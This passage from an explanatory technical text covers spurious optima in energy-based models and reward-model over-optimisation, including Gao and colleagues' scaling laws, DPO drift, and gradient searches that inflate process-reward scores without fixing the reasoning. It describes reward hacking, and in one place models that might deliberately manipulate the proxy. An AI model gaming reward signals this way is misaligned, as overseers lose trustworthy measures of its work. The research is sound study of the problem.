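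Small samples give fairly accurate variances for the strong modes but tend to underestimate those of the weak ones. Suppose J starts at 1 for two modes. The sample correctly estimates the strong mode's variance as 10, and J comes within 1 per cent of its correct value, 0.1, after 0.16 units of time. The weak mode has a true variance of 0.1, so J should be 10, but the sample gives a variance of 0.05 and J approaches 20 instead. It passes the correct value at about time 77 and reaches 19 at about time 818. Training to the end would therefore make the energy along the weak mode twice as steep as it should be, an error that stopping at time 77 would avoid while still getting the strong mode right.

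This error makes the valley too narrow, but it does not create a false minimum, because a Gaussian energy has only one minimum. An input half a unit from the centre along the weak mode should have an energy of 1.25, but the model assigns it 2.5. This makes its probability relative to the centre about 3.5 times too low. An optimiser that descends this energy would still reach the correct minimum, but a ranking based on it would reject some good inputs.

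Catania and colleagues found that the error in J fell and then rose during training when there were few data points per variable, but only fell when data were plentiful. The best stopping time is hard to find without knowing the true J, because it differed from the time when held-out data were most probable under the model. Looking at the model's samples doesn't help either, because their covariance reached its best accuracy well before the best stopping time and stayed level while the error in J rose. The covariance depends mainly on the strong modes, which the model learns early, whereas the error in J comes mainly from the weak ones.

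The same thing happened in a Boltzmann machine, an EBM for variables that are either +1 or −1, trained on data from an 8 × 8 grid of interacting magnetic spins. Penalising large values of J helped in both models, but choosing the best penalty again requires knowing the true answer. A more practical correction is to measure the variances on smaller and smaller subsets of the data and extrapolate the trend to an infinite sample. This reduced the error in both cases and needed no knowledge of the true model.

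It is less clear how far the result extends to deep networks. Catania and colleagues give a theoretical argument that learning also separates into fast and slow directions in very wide networks, but they only postulate that overfitting has a similar origin in more sophisticated training methods. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) reports a related pattern in a solvable model that is not energy-based. Fast directions reveal the true signal early, and slow ones carry noise that can hide it again. Depending on the signal's strength and the data's spread, the signal may never appear, may appear and persist, or may appear only temporarily.

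### Minima between the training examples

A flexible energy function can have many minima, and with little training data they may be in the wrong places. If the network could represent any function, maximum likelihood would put all the probability on the training examples. The model would have a minimum at each example and could generate only those examples.

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* traces the transition from this state to a good model as the amount of data grows, using diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from corrupted examples. The direction in which such a model moves a noisy input can be read as the downhill slope of an energy. These models train without negative samples, so their spurious minima are not caused by a sampler failing to find them.

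For a model that fits its training set perfectly, the thesis gives the energy explicitly. With training examples ξ₁ to ξ_K and noise of standard deviation s, it is

E(x) = −2s² · log Σ exp(−‖x − ξ_k‖² / (2s²))

where the sum runs over the K examples. With little noise, each example has its own minimum. With more noise the minima merge. Two examples a distance of 2 apart share a single minimum, halfway between them, once s reaches 1. The model then has an attractor, a point to which nearby inputs move, at a place where there is no training example.

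The thesis tests whether trained networks behave like this, using training points on a circle of radius 1. With 2 points, the model's minima were at those points. With 9, minima appeared that matched no training point, and some had lower energy than the training points near them. With 1,000, the minima had merged into a continuous ring of low energy. The learned energy was then close to the exact energy for unlimited data and little noise, (R − 1)², where R is the distance from the centre. This depends only on R, so it is equally low everywhere on the circle.

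The thesis repeats the experiment on four collections of images, training models on 38 different amounts of data for each, from two images to the full set. Every model generated four times as many pictures as it had trained on, and each picture fell into one of three groups:

- memorised, if it nearly copied a training image;
- spurious, if it matched no training image but the model produced near-duplicates of it;
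- generalised, if it resembled neither a training image nor another generated picture that closely.

If a model repeatedly produces the same new picture, that suggests the picture has its own energy minimum. For example, one model trained on images of shirts with two sleeves or none repeatedly produced the same shirt with one sleeve.

Memorised pictures were most common when training data were scarce, and generalised ones when data were plentiful. Spurious pictures peaked in between, at 4,896 training images for photographs of churches. Larger networks needed more training images to move from memorising to generalising, because they could memorise more. The thesis also measured how much noise a picture could withstand before the model no longer restored it. Memorised pictures generally withstood the most, spurious ones somewhat less, and generalised ones very little, which fits the idea that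 generalised pictures lie on a nearly flat surface.

A spurious picture in this sense can still be good. The one-sleeved shirt is arguably a mistake, but another example, an aeroplane with an unusually large wing, could pass as a novel design. The thesis describes such pictures as the first sign that a model can create something new, though it does not claim that they cause the later generalisation. These pictures count as spurious optima only when their true value is poor, which the experiments did not measure.

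More data removed these isolated minima near the data, but the thesis does not claim that it did so further away. The learned energy may differ from the ideal one in those regions because training includes no examples from them. This has little effect on a sampler that stays close to the circle, but much more on an optimiser that starts far from it or has an objective that leads away from it.

### Descending the energy to make a prediction

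Some systems find their answers by descending an energy function. Structured prediction energy networks, from the 2010s, are an early example. They predict several related outputs at once, such as all the tags that apply to a photograph. The network takes the photograph and a proposed set of tags and returns an energy, which should be low when the tags suit both the picture and one another. Pairing "beach" with "sea" might lower the energy, while pairing "beach" with "ski lift" might raise it.

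Trying every combination of tags is impractical, since 30 possible tags already give more than a billion combinations. The system instead lets each tag take any value between 0 and 1, so that the energy has a slope with respect to the tags. It starts from a guess, follows the slope downhill, and rounds the result to a definite set of tags. This search, which a classifier that outputs its tags in one pass does not perform, can pass through combinations that never occur in the training data, including fractional ones. If it settles in a spurious minimum, the system returns the wrong tags.

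### Colder sampling in protein models

If the low-energy regions of a learned model are often false, pushing harder towards low energy ought to make its outputs worse. In protein design the opposite can happen. Biologists train EBMs on families of natural proteins and then sample new sequences at an artificially low temperature. Temperature T divides the energy, so the sampler draws from

p_T(x) ∝ exp(−E(x)/T)

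Sampling at T = 1 draws from the model as trained. Lowering T concentrates the samples on low energies, much as lowering the coefficient β concentrates a policy on high rewards. Fields, Ngampruetikorn and colleagues (2025) say in *Understanding temperature tuning in energy-based models* that this adjustment often determines whether the resulting enzymes work.

One explanation uses a model with two kinds of state. A few good states have low energy, and many poor ones, like the vast number of sequences that make no working protein, have high energy. In one example there are three good states and seven poor ones, and ten training samples happen to include only two of the good ones. The fitted model gives those two low energy and all the others, including the third good state, high energy.

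A small training sample cannot show how improbable the unseen states are, and the fitted model tends to make the poor ones too probable. Suppose it divides 20 per cent of the probability equally among eight unseen states, seven of them poor and one good. The poor states then make up 17.5 per cent of its output. Sampling at a lower temperature makes the output more reliable but less varied. Halving the temperature cuts the poor states' share to 1.3 per cent, but it also cuts the probability of the unseen good state from 2.5 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

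In a larger version, with 20 good states and 80 poor ones, Fields and colleagues varied the amount of data and the true energy gap between good and poor states. With little data, lowering the temperature worked best when the gap was wide, and raising it worked better when the gap was small. With abundant data, no adjustment was needed.

These results depend on the measure of success. Fields and colleagues used the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's samples, which heavily penalises a model for producing poor states. Lowering the temperature never improved the KL divergence in the other direction, which penalises a model for missing good states. A protein designer who needs a few working enzymes has reason to prefer the first measure.

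Cooling works here because the fitted model correctly gives the states in its training data lower energy than the poor ones and only makes the gap too small. With two energy levels, the model cannot give a poor state lower energy than the data. When there is a spurious minimum, cooling makes the samples worse. In the three-state example with C at −2, halving the temperature raises C's share of the samples from 79 per cent to 96.

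## How true reward rises and falls as a reward model is optimised

Optimising a policy harder against a reward model is analogous to lowering the temperature of an energy-based model. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how this optimisation affects the true objective, using the 6-billion-parameter gold model described earlier to score outputs and training smaller models as proxies. Later studies still fit their formulas.

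The prompts were varied instructions, and the policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations. The team optimised it against each proxy by best-of-n and, separately, by reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that discourages large changes in any one update. The main runs had no KL penalty. With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

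"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" plots the rewards against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root behaves more like a distance than the KL divergence does. For example, shifting a normal distribution by m standard deviations produces a KL divergence of m²/2 nats, so doubling the shift quadruples the KL divergence but only doubles d.

### How far best-of-n drifts

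For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Label each output with its quantile u, the share of the reference policy's outputs that score lower. A single random output is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. The winner of n has a quantile below u only if all n outputs do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The original density is 1, which makes n·uⁿ⁻¹ the ratio of new to old probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winners:

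KL = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u)

For the winners, log u averages −1/n, which gives the earlier expression, log n − (n − 1)/n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the formula similarly, using exponential random variables in place of quantiles.

| n | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 |
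| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

Beyond small n, each tenfold increase adds about 2.3 nats, so best-of-n becomes an expensive way to move far from the reference policy.

The derivation assumes that no two outputs tie; otherwise, the formula is only an upper bound. Many papers had treated it as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed how large the error can be. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the better one almost every time. The true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

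The formula is accurate when the model rarely produces the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues prove a bound that puts its error at n = 1,000 below 0.1 nats if no output has a probability above about 1 in 20 million. Long answers easily meet this condition, but short ones may not. If the highest-scoring answer to a question has a probability of 1 in 100, the true KL levels off at 4.6 nats as the developer draws more samples. Gao and colleagues used the formula throughout, so their horizontal axis may overstate the drift on prompts with short answers.

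OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post on the underlying mathematics, describes how to draw one large pool of outputs and average over every possible subset of size n, which avoids a separate experiment for each n. With five outputs and n = 2, there are ten possible pairs. Best-of-2 picks the output with the highest proxy reward from four of them, the second-highest from three, and the others from two, one and none. The estimated gold reward of best-of-2 is therefore the average of the five gold rewards with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. This estimate is much less noisy than one made by drawing pairs at random.

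### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues looked for formulas that would describe the gold reward R, measured from the starting policy's average. For best-of-n, they settled on

R = d(α − βd)

α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β has nothing to do with the coefficient of a KL penalty. Near the start, R grows roughly as αd. The term −βd² matters more as d increases and eventually outweighs the first. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

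d = α/(2β)

and its height is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, R is back at zero and all the improvement is gone.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 150. It returns to zero at 16 nats, but best-of-n would need about 24 million samples to get there. A better proxy with β = 0.125 would double the peak gold reward to 2 and move the peak to 16 nats.

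For reinforcement learning, a different formula fitted better:

R = d(α − β log d)

Its slope is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

Substituting this back gives a peak gold reward of β times the peak distance. The gold reward returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. It declines more gently than for best-of-n because log d grows more slowly than d.

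The exponential makes the peak very sensitive to the proxy's quality. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, true reward reaches its peak of 1.4 at 7.4 nats. Reducing β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises its height to 1.8. A small error in estimating β could therefore cause a developer to stop training far too early or too late.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 before running an experiment with n up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This was a smaller extrapolation than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, rose by only 30 per cent, from 2.43 to 3.16. For reinforcement learning, they checked that curves fitted at low KL extended to higher KL, but they had already seen the higher-KL data when they chose the formula.

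Neither formula follows from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the origin, where it has an infinite slope. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but it made the extrapolation substantially worse. The proxy rewards were harder to describe than the gold ones. They grew roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line predicted them poorly.

Gao and colleagues relate α and β to regressional and extremal Goodhart. If the proxy reward grows in proportion to d, the amount by which its slope exceeds α measures the regressional loss, which comes from selecting on noise. They attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart, which is their preferred explanation for the decline in true reward, but they did not test it.

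The reinforcement-learning formula also predicts that replacing the proxy during training raises the final gold reward. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one, the gain is βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. This gain comes entirely from the β term, which is responsible for the decline, so retraining would not reverse the reduction in α caused by noise. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction, and they expect it to fail if the stages are too short.

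### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. With the policy and data held constant, both best-of-n constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as proxies grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, so only β varied. These trends let the team predict the peak gold reward for a given proxy size.

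The amount of data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Above that threshold, more data gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Surprisingly, larger proxies did not need much less data to cross the threshold. Some of OpenAI's other internal results contradicted this, so it may be specific to the set-up.

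The threshold may have existed because a reward model needs a minimum number of training steps. The team tested this by training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times. The validation loss only fell from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing would give 0.693), and the gold reward after optimisation did not change. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons took the same number of steps but reduced the loss to 0.655, so the proxies needed new comparisons rather than more passes over the old ones.

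When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same, although a stronger optimiser could plausibly find the proxy's errors sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were very small by current standards. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves might no longer hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

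The gold model is also easier for a proxy to match than human opinion is. It shares an architecture with the proxies, so its errors may be correlated with theirs in a way that human errors are not. Human labels introduce a second mismatch, because people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks correct. A policy can learn to exploit this even if the proxy predicts people's choices perfectly. The shape of the curve has generalised better than its constants. The team saw similar curves for WebGPT, a question-answering model that could browse the web, and the performance of the rubric-trained models in *Rubric Dropout* also rose and then fell.

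### Why KL cannot compare optimisers

At the same KL, reinforcement learning had improved less than best-of-n and had also over-optimised less. KL grows differently in the two methods, so this comparison does not show that reinforcement learning is safer. Best-of-n searches among outputs that the reference policy already produces, and its KL grows with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

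Some of that drift is unrelated to reward. Suppose a policy starts opening every answer with a greeting that the reference policy used 1 per cent of the time, and greetings affect neither the learned reward nor the true reward. This adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, of drift. A targeted change can add much less drift. If a tenth of the reference policy's answers are disastrous, a policy that avoids exactly those answers and otherwise behaves the same has drifted by only 0.11 nats.

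OpenAI reported that models trained with reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically drifted about 10 nats from the original model before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to drift as far. Yet for WebGPT, choosing the best of 64 outputs beat reinforcement learning with a drift of only about 3.2 nats. OpenAI suggests that best-of-64 may have benefited from visiting many more websites, so the difference may not be due to optimisation alone.

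Plotting gold reward against proxy reward made the two methods look much more alike. Reinforcement learning needed a larger increase in proxy reward to match the early gains of best-of-n, but its gold reward then peaked higher. KL is still useful for tracking a single method, since each method's curves were regular and peaked in consistent places. However, a KL limit of 10 nats found with one optimiser is little help in deciding where to stop another.

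### The same curve without a separate reward model

Over-optimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on preference data without one, and without sampling new outputs during training. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the formula for the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

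r(x,y) = c · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here c is the KL penalty coefficient, written as β in the earlier formula. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. The policy's probabilities therefore serve as an implicit reward model, and a developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons.

A small c requires large changes in probability. Predicting a labeller's choice with 95 per cent confidence requires the implicit rewards to differ by 3. With c = 0.5, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's must grow by a factor of about 400. With c = 0.1, the factor is e³⁰, or about 10 trillion.

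Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of c for each. In place of a gold reward, they used GPT-4's judgements of the models' summaries against those in the data set.

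With all three methods, win rates showed the familiar rise and then decline as c fell and the models drifted further. Within a single run, loosely constrained models typically did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL kept rising. This differs from overfitting through repetition, because the models had not yet trained on any comparison twice.

The smallest model drifted furthest and began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant. In direct alignment the policy is also the reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other. The result is therefore consistent with the finding that policy size hardly matters, and it agrees with the effect of proxy size that Gao and colleagues measured.

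IPO declined least, and its largest model showed little or no decline. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards widens, so the model always has some incentive to drift further. The IPO loss is instead lowest at a fixed gap and rises if the model exceeds it.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the formula d(α − β log d) to the win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic function of KL. A quadratic function of d, the form that described best-of-n, fitted about as well as the formula. These data therefore confirm the rise and fall but cannot distinguish between the formula and the quadratic in d.

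DPO training never queries a reward model on new outputs, so the source of the failure is less obvious. Rafailov and colleagues trace it to the loss, which constrains only the responses in the data. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses that are equally probable under the reference policy. One labeller prefers the first to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever those two responses have equal probability. A policy that gives each of them 50 per cent minimises the loss, but so does one that gives each 0.5 per cent and puts the other 99 per cent on the third response, which nobody has judged.

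Small networks behaved this way in practice. The researchers built a tree of three-step action sequences, pretrained a network on three of them, and then trained it on a single comparison between two of those three. All three algorithms moved substantial probability to sequences outside the comparison data, and the sequences in the comparison often became less probable. The outcome varied between DPO runs, as expected when many policies minimise the same loss.

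Among models of the same size, there was also no discernible relationship between how accurately the implicit reward predicted preferences and how good the summaries were, so a developer could not have found the peak by watching the training loss.

### How far the preference data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no simple law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. It combines the two limits described earlier, one from drift and one from data:

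gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit.

If the reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, raising its mean by m standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least m²/2 nats, so a divergence of K nats can raise the mean by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Mroueh shows that the same limit applies to any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's, whatever the optimisation algorithm.

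The data limit the achievable reward because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which 2pM are relevant to a typical prompt. The data contain no information about the quality of other responses, so choosing one of the others gives an average reward. The optimiser can at best pick the best of about 2pM responses, and the expected maximum of that many normal variables grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

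Suppose σ = 1 and p = 0.01. For each amount of data, the table gives the highest possible gain, the KL budget at which the amount of data starts to limit the gain, and the n for which best-of-n uses that budget.

| Comparisons M | KL budget K (nats) | Equivalent n | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 170 | 2.87 |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 1,600 | 3.58 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 16,000 | 4.17 |
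| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | 160,000 | 4.69 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million raises the maximum true reward by only 12 per cent. To get any benefit from the extra data, a developer using best-of-n would also have to draw about ten times as many samples per prompt.

Aouad and colleagues therefore advise setting K near log(pM). If K grows more slowly than this as data accumulate, the policy doesn't use all the information in the comparisons, while if it grows faster, the extra drift only adds to the risk of over-optimisation. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the recommended budget is 8.0 nats.

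The constants behind that figure are uncertain. Developers cannot observe p, a stylised measure of how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others, and an error of a factor of ten in p changes the recommended budget by 2.3 nats. The bound may also be far from what is achievable. To show that gains of this kind are possible, the paper constructs a scheme that picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, the scheme ranks about 770 responses, of which about 8 are relevant to each prompt. The best of 8 is worth about 1.4 standard deviations, well below the ceiling of 4.17, and the scheme could use only about 2 nats. A better choice of pairs might close much of the gap.

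### Testing the law on language models

Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of conversations and generated 600 responses to each with a 4-billion-parameter model. Their 70-billion-parameter gold model judged 300 pairs per prompt. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. Each proxy's score was the highest average gold reward at any n up to 8,192.

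The fit to the square root of log M was also close for the two larger proxies, and it hardly changed when the team replaced best-of-n with an approximation of ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This method reweights the sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy reward. Without label noise, R² was between 0.970 and 0.992 for all three proxy sizes and both methods. With label noise, the judge chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of the labels, and R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963.

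For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M), but for the larger proxies without noise, statistical tests favoured √(log M). √M fitted clearly worse in every case, with an R² of at most 0.80. The gold rewards for individual prompts were visibly skewed, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on rewards being exactly normal.

Each fit had a free intercept and slope, so it tested the shape of the growth with M but not the predicted size of the gain. The dataset grew only through added prompts, from 600 comparisons on 2 prompts to 300,000 on 1,000, so the benefit might come partly from the variety of prompts. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts could see a different curve. The fits also concern the height of the peak, whereas the advice about K depends on its position. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and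 trained policies to future work.

### From a ceiling to a fall

The gold reward need not fall just because its ceiling levels off. The proof uses a proxy that can't be over-optimised. This proxy gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a response the data don't cover gets an average score. The policy's expected gold reward then equals its expected proxy reward. A larger KL budget only adds policies to choose from, so the best one can't have a lower expected gold reward than before.

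Real reward models lack this caution. They extrapolate, and may give an unfamiliar response a score far above average. Mroueh obtains a fall by adding an assumption about such errors: the proxy overestimates the gold reward, by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the drift. Writing δ for that proportion, and treating the drift of the proxy-optimal policy and that of the gold-optimal policy as equal, the ceiling becomes

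gain ≤ σ√(2K) − δK

With d = √K, the right-hand side becomes d(√2·σ − δd), the same form as the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.3, the ceiling peaks at 1.67 when K is 5.6 nats and reaches zero at 22 nats. The match with the best-of-n curve is suggestive but imperfect, because Mroueh's result concerns the exact solution of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, and the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning was the logarithmic one.

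The result follows largely from the assumption, which is close to a description of over-optimisation itself. Mroueh also considers a proxy that is never wrong by more than ε on any response. The gold gain can then fall short of the proxy gain by at most 2ε, however far the policy drifts. The gold reward can keep falling while the proxy reward rises only if the optimiser keeps finding responses with larger errors.

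## How gradients and reward feedback reach spurious optima

The errors an optimiser reaches depend on the information it receives and on what it can change. Some optimisers receive only the score of each output they try, while others also receive the score's gradient. An optimiser may change a single output or the weights of a model that produces outputs.

| Route | Information from each output | What changes | What it requires |
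|---|---|---|---|
| Input search | A slope for every number in the input | The input itself | A score with a computable gradient |
| Reward backpropagation | The same slopes, converted into a slope for every weight of the generator | The generator's weights | A score and a generator with computable gradients |
| Policy-gradient training | One score | The policy's weights | Only a way to have outputs scored |

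### Searching over the input

Some robot planners optimise the input to a learned cost function. Developers fit the function to recorded journeys so that similar paths have a low cost, just as data have a low energy in an EBM. To plan a new journey, the planner starts with a candidate path, stored as a list of numbers, such as 50 points with two coordinates each. It computes the gradient of the cost with respect to all 100 coordinates, moves each one a little in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats.

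Suppose a path has 100 coordinates, the cost has a slope of size 0.1 along each, and the program moves each coordinate by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the cost. Each move lowers the cost by 0.01, so together they lower it by 1. Moves of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically changing the cost by about 0.1 up or down. The advantage of following the gradient grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, so it is tenfold for this path and nearly 400-fold for an image with 150,000 pixel values.

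The planner lowers the learned cost as much by following wrong slopes as by following correct ones. If every recorded path is smooth, the data do little to determine the cost of a path that zigzags by ten centimetres at each point. A hundred small errors can then add up to give the zigzag a lower cost than any recorded path, even if no robot could follow it.

Tokens are discrete, but a language model converts each one into an embedding, a vector of typically a thousand or more numbers. The score has a gradient with respect to those numbers, so an optimiser can move the vector anywhere, including to points that match no token.

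In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used this to test three open process reward models for mathematics. They took flawed solutions to problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and searched for additions that would raise the reward without fixing the reasoning. With the smallest model, Skywork-1.5B, adding a single freely optimised vector to the end of each solution raised the average reward substantially. The paper plots this rise but doesn't give a number for it.

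The team then restricted the additions to real tokens. The search started from blends of tokens and gradually narrowed each position to a single token. The table gives the average reward for eight flawed solutions that the search did not use.

| Tokens added | Skywork-1.5B | Skywork-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.305 | 0.320 | 0.287 |
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.261 | 0.309 |
| 50 | 0.529 | 0.389 | 0.282 |
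| 100 | 0.924 | 0.377 | 0.245 |

Optimising one real token raised the reward very little, even against the smallest model. A token is one choice from a fixed vocabulary, whereas a free vector has a thousand or more numbers to adjust. A hundred tokens gave the search enough freedom to triple the reward, so restricting it to real tokens made success harder against this model but did not prevent it. The optimised tokens were mostly connecting words and formatting typical of mathematical writing.

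Tiwari and colleagues found that the high-reward region around the 100 optimised tokens was 2.2 times as large as the region around random tokens. The high scores therefore did not depend on finding one exact string. A broad region is also easier for an optimiser to find and stay in.

The larger models resisted the search better, though the test used only eight solutions and the team tried the free vector only on the smallest model. For Qwen-7B, even the best 100 tokens lowered the reward on the solutions used in the search, from 0.658 to 0.437. Qwen-7B identifies the first wrong step, and a solution's reward is its lowest step score. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that this protects it, because raising one step's score does not help if another's drops. The protection failed under reinforcement learning, which could replace the whole solution.

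### Passing the gradient back to a generator

An image generator can learn from the same kind of gradient. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it gradually over, say, 50 steps. If the reward model is a network that scores finished images, a program can compute how the score depends on each pixel, then how each pixel depends on the generator's weights.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, called their version of this method DRaFT. Let x₀ be the finished image and xₜ the noisy image with t steps still to go. Step t computes xₜ₋₁ = fₜ(xₜ, θ), where θ stands for the weights. The chain rule then gives

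dr/dθ = Σₜ (∂r/∂x₀) · J₁ · J₂ ⋯ Jₜ₋₁ · (∂fₜ/∂θ)

The factor ∂r/∂x₀ is the gradient that an input search would use. Each Jₛ describes how a small change to the image before step s affects the image after it, so the product of these factors carries the gradient back through the steps. The last factor converts this gradient into a change of weights. The formula sums the contributions of all steps because they share the same weights. The term for the final step, t = 1, has no J factors.

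Long products cause numerical problems. If each J stretched a change by a factor of 1.2, the 49 factors in the earliest step's term would multiply it by about 7,600, and that term would dominate the sum. Clark and colleagues found that the gradients grew very large as they were propagated back through more steps, so they kept only the terms for the last K steps.

Backpropagating the reward gradient through only the last K sampling steps saved computation and made training more effective. In one experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, was trained to maximise HPSv2, a learned score for human preference. The original generator's proxy reward was 0.270. After 10,000 training steps, the proxy reward was 0.303 with K = 50, 0.343 with K = 10, and 0.347 with K = 1. Even with K = 1, training affected the whole sampling process, because the generator uses the updated weights at every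 step.

DRaFT maximised a learned aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement-learning method. A faster optimiser also starts exploiting errors in the reward sooner. Clark and colleagues consider this a benefit, because developers have to find those errors before they can fix them.

Because the search works through a generator, the images it finds to exploit a model's errors still tend to look like pictures. In one experiment, the team trained the generator so that an image classifier would label its pictures of mice as cats. The mice largely kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures. A search over individual pixels can instead use patterns that the generator would never produce.

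Backpropagation can also force the developer to replace an accurate reward with a proxy. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that when the true reward has no computable gradient, as with many physical simulations, the developer must train a network to imitate it.

*VARD* (Dai, Zhuang et al., 2025) trains a network to predict the final reward from an unfinished output, which supplies a gradient at every step. The paper applies this method to rewards that have no gradient of their own, such as the variety of structures in a protein. The predictions become inaccurate as the generator changes, so *VARD* keeps retraining the predictor on new outputs and penalises departures from the original generator.

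### What happens to the images

Clark and colleagues first maximised the aesthetic score on 45 prompts, each naming a common animal. The pictures improved, then became nearly identical. The team tried to prevent this by randomly disabling up to 95 per cent of the aesthetic scorer's units during training, but it still happened. Rewarding differences between images in the same batch increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures too stylised.

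Other rewards produced different faults. A generator trained on a mixture of preference scores sometimes drew elaborate images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Prolonged training with a reward for images that are hard to compress filled them with fine texture and gave an octopus more than eight arms. The compression reward was a formula, not a learned score, so its failure came from a poor choice of objective.

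A second scorer gives a rough check on how much of an increase is real. Training on HPSv2 with K = 1 raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077. Training on PickScore, another preference model, raised it by only 0.018, less than a quarter as much. Even this smaller gain may not be a real improvement, because both scorers are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and may share some of its errors.

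Standard diversity measures compare generated images with a reference collection, so they penalise a deliberate change of style as well as a loss of variety. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure that compares only how widely the two sets of images spread, in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The generators they studied included one trained on PickScore, whose pictures of an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn no longer varied in pose or background.

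Papers from 2025 and 2026 measure more than the score optimised in training. Dai and colleagues test their image generators on new prompts and with reward models not used in training, and check how faithful the outputs are to those of the original generator. In *Explore or Converge?* (2026), Yan, Peng and colleagues optimise the aesthetic score and compare methods on 12 other measures. Three are preference scores, and the rest cover fidelity, diversity and richness of detail.

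Yan and colleagues compare the methods at the same aesthetic score. Otherwise, a method could appear to preserve variety simply because it had optimised less. They report that their method, which uses different objectives early, midway and late in denoising, improves diversity by 8.5 per cent. But all 12 measures are automatic, so an improvement could still reflect errors that the scorers share.

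### Is the reward to blame for the collapse?

Clark and colleagues take the collapse as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. Jena and colleagues dispute this, arguing that maximising expected reward leads to collapse however good the reward is.

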